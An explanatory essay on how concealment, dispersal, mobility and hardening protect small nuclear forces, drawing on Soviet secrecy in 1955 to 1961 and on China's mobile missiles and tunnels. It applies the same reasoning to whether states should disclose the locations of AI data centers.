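# Concealment as protection for small nuclear arsenals and AI data centers

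## How being hard to find protects a small force

Concealment is one of the main protections for nuclear weapons, and the states with the fewest weapons depend on it most. A government with twenty missiles cannot match a large rival's arsenal, but it can put the missiles on trucks, drive them into tunnels and keep their number secret, so that the rival is never sure of destroying them all in one strike. Some strategists now apply similar reasoning to artificial intelligence, proposing that rival states threaten the data centers behind each other's most dangerous AI projects. In 2026, attackers bombed data centers in two wars. A trailing power, meaning the state that is behind in the weapon or technology at issue, therefore has to consider whether disclosing what AI facilities it has, and where, makes them easier to attack, as small nuclear powers have long done with their missiles.

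### The disarming strike and the second strike

A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. A state that can absorb such an attack and still retaliate has a second-strike capability. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2015) say this requires enough surviving weapons to cause "unacceptable damage", though they note that analysts disagree about how much damage that is. The capability therefore depends on the force that remains after the attack, whatever its original size. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of the force will still work.

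In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND Corporation analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued against a near-consensus that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that the American bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if each bomber had its own base and a shelter that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, its chance of surviving the attack directed at it would be on the order of one in a million. The bombers in this example are sheltered and dispersed, but the attacker knows where each one is.

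Even perfect concealment would not be enough to make a retaliatory force effective, because survival was only one of six requirements Wohlstetter listed. The force also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated.

Wohlstetter compared two sides that could each destroy the other's forces to gunfighters in a Western, where whoever waits dies. Protecting the forces removes this reason to strike first, so the survivability of a weak state's forces also matters to its stronger rival. But Wohlstetter doubted that many small powers would manage to protect theirs. They would not need to guarantee as much retaliation as a superpower, but they had less money and were closer to the enemy's missiles.

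He also warned that not every kind of uncertainty should comfort a defender. A defender who does not know how accurate the enemy's missiles are gains nothing, because the attacker does know and also chooses the day of the attack. The defender benefits when the attacker is the one in doubt. A small force can create location uncertainty, which is the attacker's doubt about where the targets are at the moment of attack. For decades, China based its deterrent on a rival's doubt that it could find every missile.

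### Four protections

Hardening means protecting a target with concrete, rock or earth so that a hit does less damage. Its value depends on how close the attacker's warheads land, and they now land much closer than they used to. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If two warheads succeed or fail independently, aiming both at one silo raises those chances to about 17% and 99%.

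Deep rock still helps protect a facility. In *Counterforce Revisited*, Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter (2005) estimate that a one-megaton earth-penetrating weapon can destroy targets under up to about 300 meters of hard rock, and some existing facilities lie 500 to 700 meters down. A country that can dig a tunnel 300 meters into a mountainside can also dig one of 1,000 meters, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the length. But an attacker can shut in whatever is inside without reaching the chamber, by bombing the entrances, air shafts and power lines, for as long as aircraft or drones keep watch over the site.

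Dispersal means splitting a force among many sites so that no single hit destroys most of it. Wohlstetter thought some dispersal was essential but too much would be ruinous. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while an intercontinental missile that could destroy it on the ground cost perhaps sixteen million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the squadron cost about ten times as much as the missiles needed to destroy it. A state poorer than its attacker will therefore run out of money first if it tries to protect its force by adding bases at known locations.

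A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile, and can move between firings. Glaser and Fetter calculate how much protection a launcher gains by driving for half an hour, the flight time of an intercontinental missile. If it can travel in any direction at up to 25 kilometers an hour, it could by then be anywhere within about 500 square kilometers. A one-megaton bomb wrecks vehicles out to about two kilometers, so a single bomb has less than a 3% chance of destroying it. The launcher is much less protected if it must keep to one road in one direction. If the attacker can also guess its average speed to within 10 kilometers an hour either way, it will be somewhere on a 10-kilometer stretch of that road, and three such bombs are enough to destroy it.

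Moving a launcher protects it only by making the attacker's information about its location out of date. Glaser and Fetter point out that once an attacker has pinpointed a launcher, a fighter aircraft or armed drone can destroy it with conventional explosives. Mobility also creates problems. Wohlstetter expected nuclear-armed truck convoys on European roads to risk accidents and cause political trouble, and he saw that all mobile platforms would have difficulty receiving orders once the enemy had jammed or destroyed the communication centers.

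Concealment keeps an attacker from knowing where a target is, what it is or whether it exists. Navies put missiles on submarines because the oceans are vast enough to hide them, as the US Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Small Submarine Basing of MX*, a chapter of its 1981 study of missile basing. The United States also considered hiding missiles on land. The US Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) sets out the case for "multiple protective structures", in which crews would shuffle missiles among a much larger number of shelters so that the enemy would have to attack them all. A cheaper method, which Glaser and Fetter raise as a possibility, is to keep a weapon in a nondescript building on an industrial estate.

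### The arithmetic of hiding

Suppose a state has 20 missiles, and an attacker destroys each missile it has located with probability 0.95. This assumed figure is a little above Lieber and Press's estimate for one warhead against a silo. If the attacker has located all 20, the chance of destroying every one is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the state hides its missiles moderately well, the attacker might find each one with probability 0.8. The chance of finding and destroying any given missile then falls to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the chance of destroying all 20 falls to 0.76^20, or about 0.4%.

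| Missiles | Chance of finding each one | Chance of destroying all | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 36% | 1 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.4% | 4.8 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.0035% | 10 |
| 200 | 80% | practically nil | 48 |

A state with 200 missiles barely needs to hide them for some to survive an attack. Even if the attacker knows every location, it has only about one chance in 30,000 of destroying them all, and on average ten survive. Hiding matters more for a small force, because it turns an attack that a desperate government might risk into one that it almost certainly would not.

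An attacker with missile defenses might accept one surviving missile. If the attacker has located all 20 missiles, the chance that no more than one survives is about 74%. If the attacker finds each with probability 0.8, that chance falls to about 3%. But Glaser and Fetter expect even a primitive nuclear weapon on a large city to kill tens of thousands of people, possibly many more, and they note that an imperfect strike could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview with two American security analysts, reports a similar judgment that a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged.

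All these figures come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the outcomes are independent, meaning that the attacker's success against one missile does not change its chance of success against the next. Suppose instead that the missiles share a weakness, such as a radio code that every crew uses to report its position. With probability 0.8 the attacker breaks the code and finds all 20 missiles; otherwise it finds none. Each missile is still found with probability 0.8, but the chance of destroying the whole force is 0.8 × 36%, or about 29%, some seventy times higher than before. Even a one-in-ten chance of such a breakthrough, added to the moderately good hiding of the original example, raises the attacker's chance of destroying the whole force from 0.4% to about 4%.

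Long and Green describe how the US Navy laid hydrophones along the seabed during the Cold War to exploit a layer of the ocean that carries sound for hundreds of miles. Soviet missile submarines of the 1960s had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The hydrophones detected them there, and American submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. One sensor network covering one stretch of water exposed many submarines. The American advantage shrank in the 1970s, when longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay near home in shallower, defended waters.

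The record is thinner for missiles on land. Long and Green argue that crews probably reported their positions by radio at least periodically, and that American codebreakers may have read some of the traffic. But much of the evidence is still classified, and part of their case rests on a Russian officer citing the Western press. They also report that in the 1980s Washington set itself the goal of being able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the Soviet mobile missile force. Meeting that goal would have been a large achievement, but it would have fallen far short of a disarming strike. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous systems and nuclear risk, identifies the same gap between tracking one launcher and tracking all of a country's launchers at once.

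*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) holds that concealment has guaranteed the survival of strategic missiles up to now, but warns that even submarines and mobile missiles may become detectable. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could make them detectable by the mid-2030s. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, is more doubtful because churning seawater limits how far usable engine noise carries, however capable the listening system. The danger to a small force is a method that works against all of its missiles together, since slightly better odds against each missile would help an attacker little.

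### What an attacker wants to know

Location is the most obvious thing to hide, but an attacker planning a disarming strike needs four kinds of information.

Glaser and Fetter observe that the number of weapons an attacker could not destroy may matter more than the number it could destroy. If a state has 23 missiles and its rival knows of only 20, a perfect strike on those 20 leaves three. A rival that only suspects a hidden reserve still has to plan as if one existed.

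**Where they are.** For a silo, an old satellite photograph will do. For a launcher on the move, the information goes stale within minutes.

Decoys, empty shelters and ordinary-looking buildings waste an attacker's weapons by hiding which targets matter. The United States opened the 2003 Iraq war by dropping four one-ton bombs on what its intelligence services believed was a bunker sheltering Saddam Hussein. According to news reports that Glaser and Fetter cite, inspectors later found no underground facility there.

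An attacker may not know whether its attack worked. A collapsed tunnel entrance may have buried a missile or only delayed it. Glaser and Fetter conclude that an attacker who destroyed the launchers but not the warheads would probably have to invade to be sure of the result, even if it had no other reason to occupy the country.

A state can give up one of these and keep the others. It might announce how many missiles it has without revealing where they are, or let inspectors visit a base from which it can later move the missiles. Targetability is the extent to which an attacker can find, identify, reach and lastingly disable something. It depends on what the attacker knows, what weapons the attacker has, and how quickly the victim can repair or replace its losses.

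### Data centers, chips and weights

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that do the calculations behind AI models. Cables join the chips so that thousands can work on one job, and the site needs a large electricity supply and a cooling plant. Developers use the chips' processing capacity, called compute, to train a model, which can occupy a large cluster for months, and then to run it for users. Training produces the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive, and the owner can keep copies in several countries. Bombing the building destroys compute and interrupts whatever the chips were doing, and replacing the chips takes money, factory capacity and time. A finished model survives if a copy of its weights exists elsewhere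 and the owner has other chips to run it on.

A state at war might attack an AI data center to cut off the military and commercial services that run there. In peacetime, the motive would be fear of what a rival was building. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI is unlikely to undermine nuclear deterrence, but they told 80,000 Hours that if it did, it could give one state an unrivalled capacity to coerce the others. A government that thought this outcome likely would have reason to stop a rival's project before it succeeded. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them.

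## The Soviet Union: secrecy as cover for a small missile force, 1955 to 1961

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union trailed the United States in nuclear weapons. Its few missiles able to reach the United States stood on unprotected launch pads, and they were safe mainly because Americans did not know where the pads were or how few existed. Moscow kept both facts secret while boasting of a large force. By the autumn of 1961, American spy planes and satellites had uncovered much of what it was hiding, and a White House aide had outlined a disarming strike.

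### Why Moscow refused inspection

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the Open Skies plan, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military information and photograph each other's territory from the air. At the buffet that evening, the Soviet party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it completely. According to the American diplomat Charles Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, Khrushchev said the flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that during the war Zhukov would have given many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime.

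In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave a longer list of objections, recorded in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*. He said aerial photography would be enormously expensive, would leave out America's allies and overseas bases, and could not prevent a surprise attack without observers on the ground. It would also give a foreign state military information that it might use to launch a surprise attack. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles summarized this last point for Eisenhower by saying that the plan would reveal so much that it would frighten people. Molotov would consider overflights only in the "concluding stage" of a disarmament agreement, when fewer targets would remain.

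Soviet diplomats had already resisted inspection under the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Molotov condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate at the United Nations, said that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a news report in Papers Past.

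In *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer in the Soviet missile industry, writes that his father refused Open Skies because he feared the flights would show how weak the Soviet Union was, and that Washington might then strike before it grew stronger. By this account, he did not object to the idea itself. A son's memoir is weak evidence of what a leader thought decades earlier, but the balance of forces makes the fear plausible. By Sergei's figures, the United States had a nuclear superiority of nearly eleven to one in 1956. Molotov complained that photographs would reveal the location of targets, but if the memoir is right, Khrushchev worried at least as much that they would reveal the number of targets.

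### A few launch pads and many boasts

The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. American analysts concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The launch sites were not hardened. Woods screened them from observers on the ground, and anti-aircraft missiles stood nearby, but these offered little protection against an attacker who had a photograph of the site and could get past the defenses.

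The missiles were also slow to fire. A report that General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave President John F. Kennedy in September 1961 estimated that a launch would take five to ten minutes if the crew was on alert and the missile was fueled. It estimated up to three hours from routine standby, with the electrical equipment cold and the tanks empty. William Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), a collection of declassified records on the Berlin crisis, includes these figures.

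According to Sergei Khrushchev, the Soviet Union had only six missiles deployed in June 1961. His father, Nikita Khrushchev, talked as if there were hundreds. In January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that the Soviet Union could wipe any attacker "off the face of the earth", a threat recorded in a CIA study of his statements (CIA 1960). He also said that the country was producing missiles "like sausages". When Sergei asked how he could say this, his father laughed and said he was not planning to start a war, so the real number did not matter as long as Americans believed it was enough for a powerful response.

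Many Americans believed it, and it frightened them. If the Soviet Union had a large lead in missiles, it might destroy American bombers on the ground, as Wohlstetter had warned in 1958. Accusations that the Eisenhower administration had allowed a "missile gap" to open recurred throughout the 1960 presidential campaign. In Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric, who became deputy secretary of defense in 1961, explained that the gap had come from estimates of Soviet goals and plans, not from evidence of actual forces.

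### What the cameras found

The U-2, an American spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, first crossed the Soviet Union on July 4, 1956. Sergei Khrushchev recalls in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* that Nikita Khrushchev was reluctant even to protest, because he thought the Americans would enjoy hearing him admit that he could not stop the flights. They continued at long intervals. The twenty-fourth, on May 1, 1960, was supposed to photograph the missile test range at Tyuratam, a nuclear plant in the Urals and finally Plesetsk, where the Soviets were building launch sites for intercontinental missiles. A Soviet missile shot the plane down near Sverdlovsk before it reached Plesetsk.

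Corona satellites soon took over the search. They photographed the ground from orbit and dropped the film back to Earth in capsules. American crews recovered the first capsule in August 1960. In 1961 the main effect of satellite photography was to lower American estimates of the Soviet missile force. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written in May, list the previous year's forecasts and a first downward revision. On September 21 the intelligence agencies cut the figure again in a *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), which the State Department has since published with passages removed.

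| Estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch | In 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, May 1961 | 50–100 | possibly as many as 450 |
| All agencies except the Air Force, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Censors removed most of what the September estimate said about its sources, but the remaining text says that coverage of suspected areas had improved greatly since mid-1960. The agencies probably used more than photographs. According to the popular historian Gresham, they also used reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

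The analysts could recognize missile sites in the field because the sites looked like installations at the test ranges. They listed five confirmed or possible complexes for intercontinental missiles, including two in places nobody had suspected. Many of the suspected locations turned out to be empty. The analysts also found that most if not all Soviet medium-range missiles used fixed sites, even though their equipment traveled on trucks. The agencies had previously overestimated how mobile those missiles were.

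The search was still incomplete. The analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half the territory where intercontinental missiles were most likely to be, and the upper figure of 25 launchers allowed for some they had missed. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, told Kennedy on September 20 that he doubted the low numbers and wanted the U-2 flights to resume.

The Soviet Union had been bluffing about its ability to hit American cities. But the new evidence confirmed the earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for its medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States.

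### A raid by 41 bombers

In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev was threatening to end Western access to West Berlin. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, was alarmed by what American forces would do if fighting over the city escalated. Under the existing war plan, SIOP-62, the full force of some 2,300 aircraft and missiles would strike the Soviet Union, China and their allies with about 3,400 weapons. Planners expected the attack to kill 54% of the Soviet population. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a memorandum of September 5, Kaysen (1961) asked whether a president would order this after Soviet forces had beaten back three divisions in Germany. He proposed studying a much smaller first strike, aimed at the weapons that could reach the United States.

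Kaysen counted 88 aiming points: 46 at the bombers' home bases, 26 at staging bases from which the bombers would fly on to America, and 16 at missile sites. The first wave could leave the staging bases for later, which reduced the list to 62. These included 21 pairs close enough together for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen allowed for the loss of a quarter on the way, so about 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace. They would fan out, fly low to avoid radar, and drop all their first bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen ruled out ballistic missiles because they were too unreliable and inaccurate.

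He estimated that the initial raid might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000. American losses depended on which Soviet weapons survived. Even if only a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, because a handful of large bombs could practically wipe out New York and Chicago.

Kaysen thought the raid had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", but his own figures are a reason to doubt this. He allowed for at most eight intercontinental missile sites, and American forces could target only four of them at the time. If the other four existed, the United States still had to find them. Most of the aiming points were bomber bases, and in a crisis the bombers could move to other airfields or take off. Submarines might also be at sea.

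Even perfect information about location would not have ensured that the raid hit every target. Kaysen's annex on SIOP-62 gives an average 87% chance that at least one weapon would explode at a given aiming point, after planners had assigned different kinds of weapons to the same targets. If the small raid did equally well, and success at one point did not affect success at another, the chance of hitting all 16 missile aiming points would be 0.87^16, or about 11%. The bombers would miss, on average, about eight of the 62 points in the first wave. Surprise might have improved those odds, but the raid was supposed to follow a defeat on the ground in Germany, when Soviet missile crews would presumably be on alert and able to fire within ten minutes.

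Europe was in even greater danger. Kaysen left another 25 aiming points, mostly near the western Soviet border, to strike in a later wave or to threaten as a deterrent. Censors cut the sentence that names these targets, but the targets were apparently the medium-range missiles. Two weeks later the intelligence agencies estimated that the western Soviet Union alone had about 75 medium-range missile sites.

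Kennedy received a summary of the memorandum and sent the military a list of questions, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. At the September 20 meeting, Power recommended that if nuclear war became inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key targets. The surviving record contains no reply from Kennedy, only his request to find out how quickly the Soviets could launch. On October 11, Lemnitzer defended SIOP-62 as better than anything before it, and Burr reads his answer as tacitly rejecting Kaysen's limited option. Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline six days later.

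### What exposure changed

On October 21 Gilpatric told a meeting of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. He said American forces could retaliate so heavily that any attack provoking them would be "an act of self-destruction", but he did not say how few Soviet missiles the United States had found. Time reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. Officials also briefed NATO allies in detail, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of their governments. A letter in the National Library of Medicine, whose writer calls the administration "we", says the speech and the briefings together would have driven a Soviet intelligence officer "up the wall".

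Exposure had clearly made the Soviet Union easier to target. Nobody could have proposed bombing eight missile sites while the CIA believed there were 150 missiles at unknown locations, and Power's advice made a first strike depend on finding the targets. This supports the fear that Sergei Khrushchev attributes to his father. But the United States already had plans for striking first if it expected a Soviet attack, and Kaysen was trying to replace a catastrophic plan with a smaller one. The agencies that cut the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers still called them a grave threat to a number of American cities, so a first strike remained extremely risky even against a force that small, which had been only partly located.

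Sergei Khrushchev criticizes his father's policy for a different reason. He says the boasts helped the American military get money and started the missile race. The inflated estimates of 1960 support his claim, since officials who expected 400 to 700 Soviet missiles by 1963 had an obvious reason to order more of their own. Learning how few missiles the Soviets had removed the fear of a Soviet lead and let Gilpatric answer Khrushchev with a speech about retaliation instead of a demand for emergency rearmament, but it did not stop the American program. By Gresham's account, Power had wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually built about a tenth as many, which was still far too many to be explained by the size of the Soviet force in 1961.

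Exposure may also have helped send Soviet missiles to Cuba in 1962. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about intercontinental missiles instead of building them, and the successor to the R-7 was not ready in numbers, but he had hundreds of medium-range missiles that could hit American cities if he moved them close enough. Almost everyone in 1962 assumed that he mainly wanted to improve his strategic position. The Cold War International History Project (1992) reported that by the time of a conference in Havana thirty years later, some participants had concluded that he mainly wanted to deter an American invasion of Cuba, while others held to the older view. Sergei Khrushchev supports the view that the missiles were meant to defend Cuba. The two motives are compatible, and the shortage of intercontinental missiles would have existed even if satellites had not revealed it.

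The Soviet Union then built up its missile force. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that American forecasts during the 1960s tended to be too low, whereas earlier ones had been too high. By 1963 several dozen of the newer R-16 missiles were in place, and Kennedy was again proposing a joint flight to the moon. Khrushchev had ignored the idea in 1961 because cooperation might reveal how weak his missile force was. According to Khrushchev's son, his father now thought he had enough missiles to discourage an attack, and that everyone would benefit if the Americans knew about them.

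## China: road-mobile missiles and tunnels

China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964. Five years later, during a border conflict, the Soviet Union threatened it with nuclear attack. China then had a few bombers and medium-range missiles, and for decades afterward its force stayed so small that a superpower had a real chance of destroying all of it. Chinese leaders hid their missiles in tunnels and, unlike Khrushchev, who had boasted of missiles he did not have, said little about them. They counted on their opponents to doubt that an attack would destroy every missile.

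### Doubt as a deterrent

First-strike uncertainty is the probability that a state that attacks first will still suffer nuclear retaliation. Wu Riqiang, who designed missiles for a Chinese state company before becoming a political scientist, believes China planned its force around this probability. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), he contrasts it with assured retaliation, which requires that some weapons survive and be fired even after a surprise attack on a force at normal peacetime alert.

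A state can assure retaliation by building so many weapons that it could still strike back after losing most of them, or by always keeping a very quiet submarine at sea. It can also hold silo missiles ready to launch before the attacker's warheads land, or keep mobile launchers constantly moving. When Wu wrote, China did none of these things. It had about 240 warheads, its submarines were noisy, and it stored most warheads apart from its missiles.

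Wu cites a rule of thumb from Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but reassuring the Europeans took a 95% chance. According to Wu, Chinese leaders were satisfied with deterring their enemies and did not insist on being reassured themselves. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programs, wanted only a "rudimentary means of counter strike".

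Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, argue that China was aiming for assured retaliation. Wu disagrees, arguing that China could have come closer to this simply by putting its missiles on alert, and chose not to. But a government that wanted assured retaliation might still have kept its missiles off alert if it worried more about losing control of them, and Wu himself says that Chinese leaders put political control ahead of survivability.

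### The 1969 crisis and the threshold

Wu also thinks doubt can be too small to deter, and his example is the 1969 crisis between China and the Soviet Union. According to Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, Defense Minister Andrei Grechko urged the Politburo to use nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. Most of China's top leaders left Beijing, and on October 17 Marshal Lin Biao put all Chinese forces on alert, including the missile force.

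China's missiles at the time, DF-2s, depended on fixed equipment, and because they burned liquid oxygen, crews had to launch them within hours of fueling. Vitaly Shlykov, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, recalled that Moscow did not fear China's nuclear weapons in those years. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told Shevchenko in 1970 that a large nuclear strike would mean world war and a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla warfare. Premier Zhou Enlai told his Soviet counterpart that China would resist "to the end", and did not mention nuclear retaliation. Wu concludes that Moscow held back because of "people's war", the Chinese strategy of wearing down an invader across a huge and populous country.

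Foreign assessments of China's ability to retaliate changed after it began deploying the DF-3 in 1971. The missile used storable propellant, needed no fixed facility, and had a range of 2,650 kilometers. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, still said that the United States had some ability to disarm China. In 1974 American intelligence agencies judged that China had a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union because of concealment, mobility and hardening. China had only about 25 DF-3s, and each took about four hours to prepare for launch.

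For about ten years, foreign governments thought China could retaliate with these missiles, but Chinese leaders did not. Few regiments could fire a missile without help from the engineers who built it. Every year experienced soldiers left the service, and the force then could not operate its missiles for about six months. A missile unit first launched one unaided in March 1977, and the force went on combat duty in 1984. Wu explains that outsiders could find evidence of deployed missiles but not of whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the worst.

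Wu derives a threshold from these dates. A stronger opponent will believe that a small force can retaliate once the force has mobile missiles with enough range and takes steps to hide them. The owner's leaders also need to know that their crews can launch. Wu expects the stronger opponent to be tempted to attack a force below the threshold.

This is a low standard, and there is little evidence for it. Soviet internal estimates are unavailable, so Wu relies on a 1994 article by a Russian colonel for the Soviet view. He also dates the change from what analysts believed China could do, and gives no example of a later crisis in which a leader wanted to attack China but held back because of its missiles.

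### From the tunnel to the launch site

Wu uses Chinese press reports to reconstruct how the mobile missiles would operate in a war. In peacetime, the missiles stay in underground facilities. If Chinese leaders see signs that an enemy is preparing a nuclear attack, they can order the launchers out to hiding places, where crews camouflage them. When a launch order arrives, the crews drive to a launch site, attach the warhead and fire. The missiles can also stay underground during the attack and come out afterward. If a foreign satellite is due overhead while launchers are on the road, the crews stop and cover them.

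Solid fuel made this much easier because the missile carries its fuel inside, while a liquid-fueled missile travels with propellant trucks and takes hours to fill. China first launched the solid-fueled DF-21 from a truck in 1985, but it could fly only 1,700 kilometers. The DF-31 and the longer-range DF-31A, which entered service in 2007, were China's first solid-fueled mobile missiles with intercontinental range.

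Even these missiles are still easier to find than a single truck in open country. A DF-21 launch unit has six vehicles, including ones for power, aiming and inspection. The DF-31 cannot travel well off-road, and Glaser and Fetter calculated how much protection a launcher loses if it has to stay on a road. Chinese missiles also could be fired only from sites surveyed in advance, so an attacker could prevent the surviving missiles from launching by destroying all those sites.

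The whole sequence depends on communications, although Wu does not list them among the weaknesses. Crews need one order to disperse and another to fire, and the warheads have to reach them from separate bases. If an attacker cut communications with the crews, China might be unable to retaliate even with most of its missiles intact. If the crews used radio, an enemy could locate the launchers from the signals, as American codebreakers may have done with Soviet launchers. Wu mentions that the Soviet Union's closeness to China gave it an advantage in intercepting signals.

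### Modeling a first strike

An exchange model simulates a first strike and calculates what the victim has left to fire back. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) applied a simplified exchange model to three cases. Data on China's forces in the years of those cases, taken mainly from Wu's earlier article, show how much its position varied with the opponent.

| Year | Opponent | Chinese missiles able to reach the opponent's main territory |
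|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Soviet Union | About 110 DF-3s, 8 DF-4s and 2 DF-5s |
| 2000 | United States | DF-5s only, in fixed silos |
| 2010 | United States | About 20 DF-5s, plus truck-mobile DF-31As |

The main inputs to such a model are the number of missiles, the hardness of the silos, the accuracy of the attacker's warheads, and the chance of detecting a launcher at each stage of its journey. Alert status matters a great deal because it determines whether the launchers are still in their garrisons when the attack comes. Wu assumed that in a crisis China would move its mobile missiles to underground sites nearer their launch positions, which would give the attacker several chances to spot them.

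He found that retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. The force was especially vulnerable in 2000, when every missile that could reach the continental United States was in a silo. New mobile missiles had improved the odds of retaliation by 2010, but China still could not be confident of landing even one warhead.

Camouflage can matter as much for silos as for trucks. If an attacker knows where 20 silos are and aims two warheads at each, Lieber and Press's estimate implies a 99% chance of destroying each silo, and a 0.99^20, or about 82%, chance of destroying them all. If camouflage lowers the chance that the attacker has found each silo to 90%, the chance of destroying them all falls to (0.9 × 0.99)^20, or about 10%. Both calculations assume independent outcomes.

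Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. In the abstract of a Belfer Center seminar on the same work, *Merits of Uncertainty*, he attributes this partly to a belief in the nuclear taboo, the strong expectation that no state will use nuclear weapons first. Leaders who thought an attack nearly unthinkable would not need many surviving missiles to feel safe. But we cannot tell from the model whether doubt about the missiles kept the United States from attacking in 2000 or whether Washington had no reason to attack.

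Some Chinese analysts worried more about coercion than about an actual strike. Two of them, Li and Nie, warned in a paper summarized by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2009) that American space radar might one day track mobile missiles. They considered a first strike inconceivable but feared that American leaders who felt able to disarm China would press it harder in a dispute.

### The "Underground Great Wall"

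In the summer of 1995, after more than ten years of work, China finished a system of underground facilities for its strategic missiles. The details are classified. Foreign news reports described a series of sites connected by tunnels, and Chinese state television later showed passages large enough for heavy vehicles, with rails on the floor.

A Wall Street Journal article in October 2011 brought wide attention to a study of the tunnels led by Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University. The network was reportedly 3,000 miles long. Karber asked why China would need so much tunnel for the roughly 300 warheads that American intelligence estimated it had, and the article claimed that China had around 3,000 warheads.

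Acton (2011), in *The "Underground Great Wall"*, answered that the evidence for the large number was worthless. Press reports of 2,350 Chinese warheads, which the article cited, originated in an online essay by a student in Singapore who had used bogus intelligence. Another estimate was extrapolated from a 1960s American forecast of how many warheads China would have in 1973, on the assumption that China had kept building at the same rate ever since.

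Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, also rejected the inference from tunnels to warheads. A state that fears a disarming strike has reason to build far more hiding places than it has missiles. The United States once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. Such a state would probably build a very long tunnel network even if its force were small. The network could also hold a large force, so its length is poor evidence of the arsenal's size.

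Wu offered a better check, based on how much bomb material China had. Outside experts estimated its stock at 1.8 tons of weapon-grade plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. If each thermonuclear weapon takes 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 of uranium, the plutonium is enough for 450 weapons and the uranium for 640. Wu assumed that China kept half the material in reserve, which left enough for 200 to 300 warheads. An arsenal of 3,000 would have taken 12 tons of plutonium, nearly seven times the estimated stock.

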